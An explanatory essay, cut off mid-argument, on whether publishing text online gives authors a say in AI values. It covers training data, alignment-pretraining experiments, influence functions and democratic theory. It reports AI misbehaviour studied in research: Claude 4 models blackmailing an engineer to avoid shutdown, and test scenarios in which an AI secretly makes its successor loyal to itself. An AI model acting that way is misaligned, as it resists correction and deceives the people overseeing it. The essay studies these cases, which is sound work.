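# Does shaping AI through published text count as having a say in its values?

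## What does it mean to say that publishing online is a vote on AI?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write from an enormous collection of existing text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where people posted recipes, serialised novels and forum arguments for their own reasons. Anyone who has posted there (a web author, for short) may have had some small part in shaping what these models favour, refuse and treat as important, which is roughly what people mean by an AI's values. Some writers now describe publishing online as voting on what AI becomes, and keeping quiet as giving up that vote.

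The claim goes back to Gwern Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* of August 2024. Branwen is a pseudonymous essayist who saw early that language models would keep improving as they grew, and people who build AI read him closely. Patel, a podcaster, quoted his remark that there had "never been a more vital hinge-y time to write", and asked whether he meant that each writer steers the model slightly or that a writer's values and persona will persist somewhere inside it. Branwen said he meant both. By writing, he said, "you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth" with "tokens it has to predict". (The Shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and a nickname for language models among people who find them inscrutable.) He said that people who don't write are abdicating the future, or their role in it, and that voting for a favourite politician and recycling won't make up for it. He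 also argued that a value nobody has put into text online doesn't exist for the AI, which he thinks is dangerously close to saying that the value won't exist.

In the same answer, Branwen adds that unless you hold one of a handful of key roles or work at a leading AI lab, your influence "rounds off to 0". It isn't obvious how this fits with the talk of voting. He may have in mind only the people who neither write nor hold such a role, or he may think that writing is a vote and that each vote has very little influence.

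The remark Patel quoted comes from Branwen's short post of 21 August 2024, *You Should Write More Online*. The post answers people who keep their writing off the web so that AI companies can't collect it. Branwen tells them that they are erasing themselves, including their facts, preferences and goals, from future models. A good part of his case is self-interest: he would pay to have his website in the training data, and he uploads his own source code, with long explanations, so that models get better at the things he wants from them. His larger argument is that timing matters, because future models will learn partly from text that earlier models produced, so a small influence now might carry through everything that follows. He asks who knows how much it will matter "to be represented" in the first datasets. The post makes a claim about influence and being present in a record, without mentioning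 voting. The interview, from the same month, turns it into a claim about voting.

### How web text gets into a model

A token is the unit of text a model processes, and it can be anything from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English are about 75 words.

Developers gather text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The Common Crawl foundation runs one and gives the results away; its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl as a source, along with Anthropic's own crawler, licensed datasets, physical texts the company acquired, chats from users who allow it, and synthetic text, which other AI models wrote. A website's operator can ask crawlers to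 stay away with a small file called robots.txt, which Anthropic's crawler respects "where appropriate", but someone who comments on a forum doesn't control the forum's robots.txt. Developers then discard much of the text they gather. OpenAI, for example, describes removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety before training. This filtering, together with choices about what text to repeat or generate, is called data curation.

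Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token the author wrote, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the author's token would have scored higher. The procedure minimizes a penalty of −log *p*, added up over the whole collection, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the author's token. Suppose a blogger writes that keeping hens in cages is cruel, and the model had given "cruel" a probability of 0.05. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 3.0. If the probability rose to 0.06, the penalty would drop to about 2.8. (A real adjustment from one sentence would be far smaller.) Branwen's phrase about currency therefore has a literal sense, because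 the model has to predict every token that reaches the training set, and each one slightly influences the parameters.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, and it will continue a tirade about as readily as a sermon. Post-training turns it into an assistant that behaves as the developer has chosen, through further training on examples and on judgments about which of two answers is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. Paid workers help by choosing between answers and by trying to provoke bad ones. Web authors supply text for pretraining, mostly without knowing it, but the developer decides what to collect, what to keep and what the finished assistant should be like.

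One author supplies a tiny share of a model's training data. OpenAI (2026) puts the training text for GPT-6 Astra at more than 10 trillion tokens, or at least 7.5 trillion words, and Anthropic gives the same range for Claude Opus 5. A writer with a million words online, about ten novels' worth, would supply at most one token in 7.5 million, assuming that the developer keeps all of it and uses every text once. A person with 10,000 words of forum comments would supply one in 750 million. A ballot in a national election is a tiny share too, so the comparison with voting can survive these numbers. But ballots in an ordinary election weigh the same, while the writer's share here is a hundred times the commenter's even before any filtering. The developer can then change that ratio by repeating one text and dropping another.

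A voter also normally knows that their ballot went into the box, but web authors mostly can't find out whether their writing went into a model's training data. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collects and grades them. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that the lab found, and 46 models for which it found none but thinks the law requires one. The lab gives the summaries for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a D+ for usefulness. Where the template asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, Anthropic lists kinds of site, such as reference sites and technical documentation, so authors can't tell whether their own blog was included.

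### What other writers have made of the claim

Other writers besides Branwen now address AI on purpose. In *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, October 2025), the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans reports that there aren't many, though some are influential, and he traces all serious discussion of the idea back to Branwen. The economist Tyler Cowen announced in a Bloomberg column at the start of 2025 that he had begun to think of himself as writing for AI as well as about it. Cowen wants to widen his influence and to teach the models about things he cares for. He also thinks that everybody who posts in public is already writing for AI, whether they want to or not. That would be strange for a vote, which people usually cast on purpose. Public relations people want chatbots to repeat their clients' messages, so they advise clear structure and plenty of headings.

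Kagan-Kans sees two possibilities for how much online writing could influence a far more capable AI. Ideas that enter the training data now might gain strength with each round of training, as Branwen hopes, or their effect might weaken as models rely less on what people wrote and more on their own reasoning. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told him that people would still have some influence in the second case, but "an overall rather uninspiring amount". Kagan-Kans doesn't think this is a reason to stop writing. He says people vote without expecting to change the result, because it matters morally to express your wishes.

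That's a fair reason to write, but it changes the comparison. Branwen said that writing is like voting in its effect, whereas Kagan-Kans says that it's like voting in why a person might bother. The same reason would also justify praying, or writing to an editor who never opens letters, so a person can have a voter's motives even when there is no election.

Some people who would rather withhold their data also have this worry. A reader of WIRED's advice column asked whether opting out of AI training would reduce their influence. The columnist presented both the comparison with voting and the view that one person's data is negligible, without deciding between them.

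It may not be necessary to choose between the two views, because one is about how much influence a person's data has and the other is about whether contributing it is the kind of influence that voting is. A single ballot almost never settles a national election, but hardly anyone concludes that the voter had no say. Burglars have had an enormous effect on the design of front doors, and nobody would call that a say in the design. So measuring how much one blog affects a model would neither refute Branwen nor prove him right, whether the effect turned out to be tiny or large.

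### Three claims inside one

The voting claim is easier to judge once it comes apart into steps.

1. Text that people publish online affects AI models.
2. The effect carries the authors' values, so that a model moves towards what an author favours.
3. The authors therefore have a say in what the models value.

Published text, taken as a whole, affects models because they learn from it in pretraining. Any one author whose words reach the training set is one of many partial causes of how the model turns out, even if it would have turned out much the same without them. The size of such effects has to be measured by experiment.

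It's much less certain that the effect carries the author's values. A model learns to predict what people write, and it can predict a view without coming to hold it, much as a novelist can write a persuasive speech for a murderer. The collection includes the egg industry's replies as well as the blogger's writing on caged hens, and the model has to predict both. Congdon, a blogger who took up Branwen's advice in January 2025, gives another example. The writer Patrick McKenzie has long described a tone he calls the "Dangerous Professional", that of a calm, well-informed person whose complaint a bank had better take seriously. People report that they can now ask a model for a letter in that style and get one that works. McKenzie's writing has plainly affected what a model can do on request, but this needn't change what the model favours when nobody asks.

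Branwen supplies a case on each side. The happy one concerns himself. He reports in the 2024 post that models sometimes take on a "Gwern" persona, a sort of mentor, when a conversation turns to what they are. An observer of models who goes by Janus traces this to Branwen's early writing about GPT-3, in which he asked with some sympathy what it is like to be such a thing. If that's right, something of his attitude came through along with the information. (It's an anecdote, about a very unusual author.)

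In 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. According to Branwen, later models from several companies treat Roose badly because text about the episode portrays him as a liar who invades privacy. Branwen offers no test of this claim. If it's true, Roose's writing has had about as strong an effect on models as a journalist's could, but not one he would have chosen. Branwen takes the episode as a warning against careless writing. It is equally a warning against inferring "my values are in the model" from "my text changed the model". Even if a value does get in, the developer can strengthen it or train it away in post-training.

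Suppose an author's text gets into the training data and shifts the model towards what the author cares about. The author may still not have had a say in the model's values. Consider a park where the paved path runs round two sides of a lawn. People in a hurry cut across the grass, and after a year or so they have worn a track from corner to corner, which the parks department paves. Together the walkers caused that decision, and it suits them, but none of them had a say in where the path should go. They were only walking to the station, and the department could have put up a fence instead without overriding anyone's input, because no one had given any. A neighbour who wrote to the department during a public consultation, asking it to leave the grass alone, had more of a say than the walkers, even though she lost and had less effect on the park.

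People call this voting with your feet, and the phrase is harmless as long as no one takes it to describe an election. The neighbour, unlike the walkers, meant to affect the decision, knew that her letter would feed into it, sent it to the people deciding, and could expect them to consider it. Theorists of democracy look for roughly these conditions when they count influence as a person's own input. Someone can affect an outcome, even in a way they welcome, without meeting any of them. So the fact that published text affects models isn't enough to give an author a say in AI values, even if the effect carries the author's values. The rival comparison is a census, in which officials count a district's residents and use the figures to decide, for instance, how many schools it needs, without asking any resident what the district should do.

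## How much can published text change a model's values?

Researchers can test how text affects a model on a small scale by training models that differ only in part of their text and comparing how they behave. Nobody is going to retrain a leading model to measure the effect of leaving out one person's blog.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with writing about AI itself. The web holds a great many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off, and Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learns from such text tends to behave that way. (Researchers call such behaviour misaligned. An aligned AI behaves as the people responsible for it intended.)

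The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better-quality text in a late part of pretraining called midtraining. The baseline model trained on ordinary text throughout. For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that discuss AI or portray sinister thinking machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two models trained on the ordinary text plus roughly 1% extra in synthetic documents, which language models wrote as news stories, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of text. One model's synthetic documents show an AI facing a tempting choice and taking the misaligned action, while the other's show an AI facing the same kind of choice and behaving well, often after considering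 the alternative.

The test was a set of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers put each question in eight formats, with the options in both orders, because small models are often biased towards the first option. They drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents describe situations like those in the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect carries over to scenarios the documents weren't written for.

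The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The last column comes from a second test, after post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment stories added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Alignment stories added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

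Random choice would score 50% on this test, so the baseline's 45% shows no strong tendency either way. The misalignment stories only raised the score to 50% and made no difference on the textbook questions. The alignment stories had a far larger effect, almost all of which carried over to the textbook questions.

The filtered model is the most informative for web authors because the difference there comes from text that people wrote. Removing the web's ordinary discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. That discussion had therefore increased the model's misaligned choices, though many of the people who wrote it must have been warning against such behavior.

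The effect was also rather narrow. Tice and colleagues tried midtraining on some 880 million tokens of out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest this is because those documents were more like the test, and because most of a novel is plot and scenery. The four models hardly differed on a standard personality test covering traits such as agreeableness.

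In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political opinions in real training text with those expressed by models. They sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families and used language models to label each document's position on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. Then they tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. About 5% of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. Across the eight issues, the positions in the data and the positions of the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models already showed this pattern before any post-training.

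This result suggests that opinions pass from text to model, but it covers only eight issues. The datasets are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a dataset it had never trained on nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that they have shown correlation, not causation. To show causation, someone would have to repeat the filtering experiment with, for example, articles about migration.

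### Does the effect survive post-training?

People mostly use models that have been through post-training, so an effect that post-training removes wouldn't matter much to them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They repeated the article questions with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The baseline model picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with alignment stories picked it 9% of the time. Post-training had narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25.

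Surprisingly, the model trained on misalignment stories scored 21%, better than both the baseline and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues think that plentiful examples of bad behaviour early in training may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target. Whether such stories make the finished model better or worse seems to depend on when the developer adds them. When they were added only during midtraining, or only at the very end of pretraining, the finished models scored 42% and 43%, worse than the baseline.

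These numbers may not apply directly to Claude or ChatGPT. The models were small, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per mixture of text. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily to reward models for good results on tasks. The test was also multiple-choice, and a model that picks one action from a list might act differently when working through a long task with real tools.

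OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on about 340 million tokens of the alignment documents, another on the same amount of the misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice's own questions, the three copies came out in the expected order, but closer together. In conversational tests, the alignment and misalignment copies showed no consistent difference, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests where the model used tools to carry out a task, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making misbehaviour a more salient topic, whether the AI in them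 behaves well or badly.

Anthropic got a more encouraging result. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted largely of ordinary chat. They think that where this training didn't apply, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic situations, most likely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in such a scenario when the AI wasn't named Claude.

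They then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs behaving admirably. A large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. If the diagnosis is right, generations of science fiction writers affected how a commercial model behaved, until the company noticed and trained against it.

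It isn't certain why the two companies' results differ. They used different documents, and their later training also differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct maths and code.

An experiment from September 2026 makes this second explanation more plausible. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which shares the work out fairly, or hire whichever crew is cheapest. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 worked examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When tested on cases where the two choices differed,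 the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheap crew over the fair one, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

The documents had a large effect as long as the later examples left the matter open, and very little once a few of the examples pointed the other way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report the favourable half of this too: two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they trained beforehand on different documents about how they should behave. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples.)

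Other studies show how quickly post-training can change the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two popular sets of conversations and asked it about immigration as training went on. With one set, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. With the other, neutral answers barely increased and the model became more favourable to immigration. The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed little. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a strong lean towards the typical answers of one American party's supporters. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers removed even the strongest lean, but some other post-training methods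 did not always do so.

These two studies show that a developer has strong tools for changing a model's opinion on a particular subject. They don't show that post-training erases values learned from web text in pretraining, because neither looked at such values. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice's experiment, now says that leading labs use its technique, but that it is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" against the post-training of commercial models.

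Web text probably matters most on subjects the developer hasn't thought to address. There may be many of these, since no company can write examples for everything. But the developer controls which subjects are left out, and can address more of them after seeing how the model behaves, as Anthropic did with blackmail.

### Tracing behaviour to particular texts

All of these experiments add or remove millions of tokens of text. To measure how their own blog affected a model, an author would need to compare that model with one trained on everything except the blog. Retraining a model for every document on the web is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect instead, most often with a tool called an influence function.

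Take the blogger who wrote that keeping hens in cages is cruel, and suppose that a model has just told somebody the same thing. Call the blog post *z* and the model's answer *q*. The influence of the post on the answer is roughly

*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*z*) is the gradient of the training penalty on the post, which lists how fast the penalty changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and *g*(*q*) is the corresponding gradient for the answer. If the parameter changes that make the post more predictable also make the answer more predictable, the two gradients point in similar directions and the score is high. The matrix *H* describes how the slope of the average penalty changes as the parameters change. Dividing by *H* corrects for the same push moving some combinations of parameters much further than others.

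For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too big to compute, so every practical method approximates it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change could lower the penalty, which is rarely true of language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these problems affect the results. In earlier work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases. Another team found that an ordinary keyword search was better than the influence method they tested at finding documents that stated a fact.

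In a more careful check, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. They confirmed that the models learned it from those sentences and tested whether influence methods would pick out the same sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact.

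A value is harder to trace to particular texts than a simple fact, such as the capital of Poland. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) try to trace broad traits instead of single answers, because methods that start from one answer can pick out texts with similar wording rather than similar meaning. Different methods can also give different results about whose data mattered. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An author might do this to prove their influence, or a company might do it to deny that influence.

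Better methods wouldn't remove every difficulty. If a thousand bloggers have made the same point about hens, removing one blogger's posts, like removing one vote from a landslide, changes almost nothing, though removing all of them might change a lot. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that this sort of redundancy makes tracing less accurate. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that removing documents one at a time can miss the effect they have as a group.

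### One author and one vote

The earlier writer's million words online come to about 1.33 million tokens, which would be 0.00024% of the 550 billion tokens that Tice's models trained on. The stories the researchers added made up about 1%. Matching that amount would take about 4,100 such writers, all writing about AI and taking the same view.

In a collection of 15 trillion tokens, which is closer to the scale used to train leading models, the writer's share would be about one in 11 million. Roughly 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, so that share would be about fourteen times one voter's share of the ballots. The forum commenter with 10,000 words would have about a seventh of a voter's share.

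These figures don't show what share of the effect a text has. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues added the alignment stories only at the very end of pretraining, using 500 million tokens, about a tenth of the amount in their main experiment. Tested before post-training, the model picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time, compared with 9% when the full amount was spread over the whole of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that 14 million tokens of stories, about as much as ten of our million-word writers would produce, were enough for a significant improvement. In the shipping experiment, 164 examples had more effect than 190 million tokens. Influence isn't proportional even within a single set of fine-tuning examples. Liu and colleagues found that the more common opinion usually had a bigger majority in the model's answers than in the examples. A text's effect depends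 heavily on where in training it is placed and what comes after it, neither of which its author controls.

A voter's chance of deciding an election also differs from their share of the ballots. If a candidate wins by two million votes, no single ballot made the difference. The chance of casting a deciding ballot depends on how close the race is and, in American presidential elections, on where the voter lives. A ballot in Pennsylvania had a much better chance of deciding the 2024 election than one in Wyoming, though each was the same fraction of the national total. Text only shifts a model's parameters slightly, with no tie to break, and the shift may never change an answer that somebody sees.

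The voter in Wyoming had a say despite having a tiny share, so an author could too. But a large share isn't enough to give an author a say. In Tice's experiment, several language models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote the alignment stories. They produced thousands of times as much text as a prolific human writer could, and that text reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Yet it would be strange to conclude that GPT-5 Mini had a say, because the researchers decided what the stories should be about, how they should end and how many to use.

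## What turns influence into a say?

If the size of a person's influence doesn't settle whether they have a say, something else must, and philosophers and political scientists were trying to identify it long before language models existed. They were thinking of ballots and petitions, but much of what they found also applies to published text.

### Getting your way and having influence

In *Rule Over None* (2014), a two-part article on what justifies democracy, the philosopher Niko Kolodny distinguishes several things that people tend to lump together as "having a say."

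Suppose five friends are choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pizzeria, and one of them, Ana, wants Thai food. If the others book the Thai restaurant without asking her, she gets what she wanted but didn't affect the choice. Kolodny calls this correspondence, which means that the outcome matches what a person wants, however the match came about. If they ask her first and her answer makes the Thai restaurant more likely, she has influence.

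Influence can be stronger or weaker. If it's Ana's birthday and the others will go wherever she likes, she has control. If they take a vote and the other four split two against two, she is decisive because her vote settles the matter, but she doesn't have control, because she would have lost if three of the four had voted against her. If the other four all want Thai food too, she is neither decisive nor in control, but her vote still adds something to the Thai side. Kolodny thinks of this as contributing one force among many. A person pulling on a rope, for example, adds to the pull even if his team would have won without him. Most voters only ever have this sort of influence on an election, and a web author could hardly have any other sort on a model.

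Kolodny follows Alvin Goldman in measuring a vote's contribution by how often it would be decisive if every pattern of the other votes were equally likely. Ana's four friends can vote in 16 ways, six of which are ties, so her vote would be decisive six times in 16. For a simple majority vote with a large even number *n* of other voters, the chance is close to √(2/(π*n*)). That comes to about 8% for 100 other voters and one in 15,600 for 155 million. The measure leaves out how people are likely to vote, so that nobody counts as having less of a say merely because most of their neighbours disagree with them. The results therefore aren't the real odds of deciding an election.

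The direction of the influence matters too. A decision is positively sensitive to Ana's judgment when her favouring an option pushes the result towards that option. If a friend always backs whatever she opposes, she affects the vote through him, but in the wrong direction. Similarly, voters would not have a say in an election if clerks credited every ballot to the voter's least favourite candidate. Something like this may have happened to people who warned about misaligned AI. Their writing had an influence, but the model that Tice and colleagues trained without such text behaved better.

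Kolodny thinks a democratic decision requires people to have an equal opportunity for informed influence, but they don't have to use it. That opportunity includes being able to find out what they need to know to form a judgment and act on it. Suppose a town holds a public hearing about a new road on Tuesday and releases the plans on Wednesday. Residents can speak at the hearing, but they don't know where the road would go, so the opportunity is of little use. If the plans had come out a month earlier, a resident who read them and stayed at home would have had the same opportunity as the neighbours who went.

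Kolodny argues that a benevolent dictator could give people correspondence, and that only one person can have control over any decision. He also doubts that an individual's slight contribution to a national election could make anybody self-governing. He therefore thinks that the value of democracy lies in equality, because if everyone has the same opportunity for influence, nobody is anyone else's political superior.

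### Joint authorship

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, the philosophers Lovett and Zuehl say they think equality can't be all that makes democracy valuable. They imagine a country that replaces its legislature with an algorithm, written by a reliable deity, that takes in the country's social conditions and returns perfectly just laws. The laws would be better than any real country's, and nobody would be anyone's political superior, because everyone would be equally powerless. Lovett and Zuehl think the citizens would still have lost something, because they would no longer make their own laws.

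No single citizen was ever the author of a law, of course. But people can be authors jointly, as the members of a jazz quartet are the authors of a performance that none of them controls. According to Lovett and Zuehl, people are joint authors of an outcome when it expresses an intention that they share. They take their account of shared intentions largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman, and it has three conditions:

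1. Each person aims for the group to do the thing together.
2. Each person has a plan for contributing, and the plans are compatible.
3. Most of them will carry out their plans just in case they think enough others will do the same for it to help.

Suppose a couple decide to paint their house blue. Both want the two of them to paint it. One plans to do the front and back, the other the sides, and neither will start unless the other is going to do their share. If the house turns blue as a result, they are joint authors of its colour.

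Lovett and Zuehl apply the same idea to Social Security, the American pension system. Suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters wanted to create it together with their fellow Democrats, and so planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt as long as enough other people might vote for him too. If their votes put Roosevelt in office, and that led to Social Security in 1935, those voters were its joint authors.

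The shared intention has to help cause the outcome. No one person has to be decisive, because a vote for the winner is a partial cause of the victory even in a landslide. But it isn't enough that people like the outcome or would have chosen it if asked. Lovett and Zuehl reject lottocracy, a system in which citizens drawn by lot make the laws, on these grounds. Even if everyone else would have passed the same laws, their wishes had no effect on which laws passed.

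The outcome also has to come about in the right way. Suppose the residents of a street plan a campaign for a pedestrian crossing. A driver who is reading about it in the local paper at the wheel hits a lamp post, and the council puts in a crossing because of the accident. Although the residents' plan caused the crossing, the crossing doesn't express that plan. Philosophers call a causal route like this deviant. Lovett and Zuehl admit that nobody has a good definition of deviance, though most people recognise a case when they see one.

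To have a say, people also need real options. The labourers forced to build the pyramids worked together on a shared task, and some may have wanted to see it finished. Lovett and Zuehl don't count them as joint authors of any pyramid, because they couldn't have decided as a group to build cubes or go back to their farms. Anyone who started organising would have been executed. The same goes for privates in the American army that helped to liberate France. They presumably shared the generals' goal, but if they had preferred to invade Belgium, they would have faced a court martial for trying to arrange it. Lovett and Zuehl also consider a country that elects a right-wing party, when a foreign power would have installed that party by force if the Communists had won. The voters got the government they chose, but their authorship of it is impaired. People who wrote an AI's training text are in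 a somewhat similar position if the developer would train away any value it disliked, even if the developer happens to like the values they supplied.

The people who wore a track across the park lawn each helped cause the new path, and they could all have walked around. But they had no shared intention. None of them aimed to make a path together, and each would have cut across the grass whether or not anyone else did.

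Joint authorship also bears on the tiny shares of influence in large groups. Lovett and Zuehl think a person's authorship depends on how much influence they have together with the others who share their intention. This is their reply to critics who doubt that one voter among 300 million is the author of much, which they say assumes that authorship is proportional to individual influence. A drummer in a vast marching band contributes very little of the sound, but is still a joint author of the music. If Lovett and Zuehl are right, a web author's share of one token in 11 million doesn't rule out authorship of a model's values, but it becomes much more important whether web authors share an intention with anybody.

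In one respect, joint authorship is a stricter standard than having a say. Lovett and Zuehl accept that a voter whose side loses isn't an author of the policies that follow. They soften this by pointing out that losers may have won earlier elections, and that people who disagree about how much to spend on Britain's National Health Service may all share the intention that it should exist. But a losing voter still had a say in the election she lost. She did the same thing as the winners, and officials counted her ballot along with theirs. So a test for having a say can borrow Lovett and Zuehl's condition about intentions without requiring that people get what they intended.

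### Voice and participation

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted two responses to a firm or organisation that lets people down. They can leave, which he called exit, or use voice, which he defined as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping from it. Because an attempt is enough, a customer who complains to the baker about his bread has used her voice even if he ignores her. If she quietly switches to another bakery instead, she hasn't used it, even if the loss of trade makes him improve his bread.

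Exit can therefore change more than voice does. Voice differs in that the person tells somebody what is wrong. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes a passage in which Hirschman describes voice as "direct and straightforward rather than roundabout", and contrasts it with a secret vote "in the anonymity of a supermarket". He also thought voice ranged from faint grumbling to violent protest. He observed that people who use it typically put time and effort into trying to exert influence. Web authors put plenty of time and effort into what they publish, but they are usually trying to do something other than exert influence.

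Political scientists needed something more precise, because they wanted to count how many people take part in politics and had to decide which activities to include. Van Deth (2014), in *A conceptual map of political participation*, offers a series of questions to put to any activity, in this order:

1. Is it behaviour, and not just an attitude or an interest?
2. Is it voluntary?
3. Do people do it as citizens, and not as politicians, officials or other professionals?
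4. Does it take place within government, the state or politics?
5. If not, is it targeted at government, the state or politics?
6. If not, does it aim to solve a problem that a community shares?
7. If not, do people use it to express political aims?

An activity must pass the first three tests. Passing any one of the others then makes it political participation, though the kind depends on which one it passes. Voting passes the fourth, a street demonstration the fifth, and a neighbourhood committee the sixth. Refusing to buy a brand of trainers in protest against child labour passes only the seventh. Refusing to do something can count as behaviour, but only if the person could have done it, so not buying trainers that aren't for sale can't be a boycott.

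Van Deth leaves intention until last because both requiring it and ignoring it cause problems. If political participation requires a political intention, then whether something is participation depends on what the person says about it. Repairing a bicycle becomes participation as soon as the owner describes it as political, and voting stops being participation when somebody does it for private reasons, as in van Deth's example of a man who votes for a party he doesn't prefer in order to avoid a row with his wife. But if intention doesn't matter at all, there is no way to tell the boycott from not buying shoes, and anything that happens to affect politics counts as participation unless some other requirement excludes it.

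He avoids this problem by considering intention only when nothing else can settle whether an act is political. Casting a ballot is political whatever the voter's motives, because it is part of an election. A demonstration is political because of its target, which an observer can usually identify from the location and the placards. Whether an act like buying shoes is political depends entirely on the person's intention.

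When these questions are applied to AI, the people who decide what a model should value take the place of the government. Posting on the web is voluntary, and most people don't do it in a professional role. Journalists do, and van Deth excludes them along with politicians and lobbyists. But unlike a ballot in an election, a web page isn't part of any official procedure for deciding AI values. So van Deth's reason for ignoring a voter's intentions doesn't apply to a blogger who posts about hens, and what she was trying to achieve matters a good deal.

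### Four conditions for having a say

Other definitions also include intention and target. The encyclopedia entry *Political participation* (Hutter and Lorenzini, 2017) lists five features that most definitions share. Two of them are that people intend their action to influence someone else's decision and that they direct it at a political outcome. The other three are close to the first three of van Deth's questions.

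Together, these theories suggest that influence over a decision amounts to a say when it meets four conditions: intention, awareness, directedness and uptake. Kolodny, Lovett and Zuehl, Hirschman, and van Deth were answering different questions, and none of them gives all four.

To have a say, a person must act with the aim of influencing the outcome. This condition of intention comes from Lovett and Zuehl's idea that an outcome should express what people intend, and from Hirschman's definition of voice as an attempt. Suppose a tenant writes to her housing office to ask when the lift will be working again, because she has a pram and wants to know whether to go and stay with her sister. She knows that the office records such letters and considers each one carefully when it decides which buildings should get new lifts, but she isn't trying to affect that decision. Her letter counts towards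 the decision, and the people who make it receive the letter and give it proper attention. But it would be a stretch to say that she had a say in where the new lifts should go, because she was only asking a question. She could have had a say if she had sent a very similar letter in order to influence the decision.

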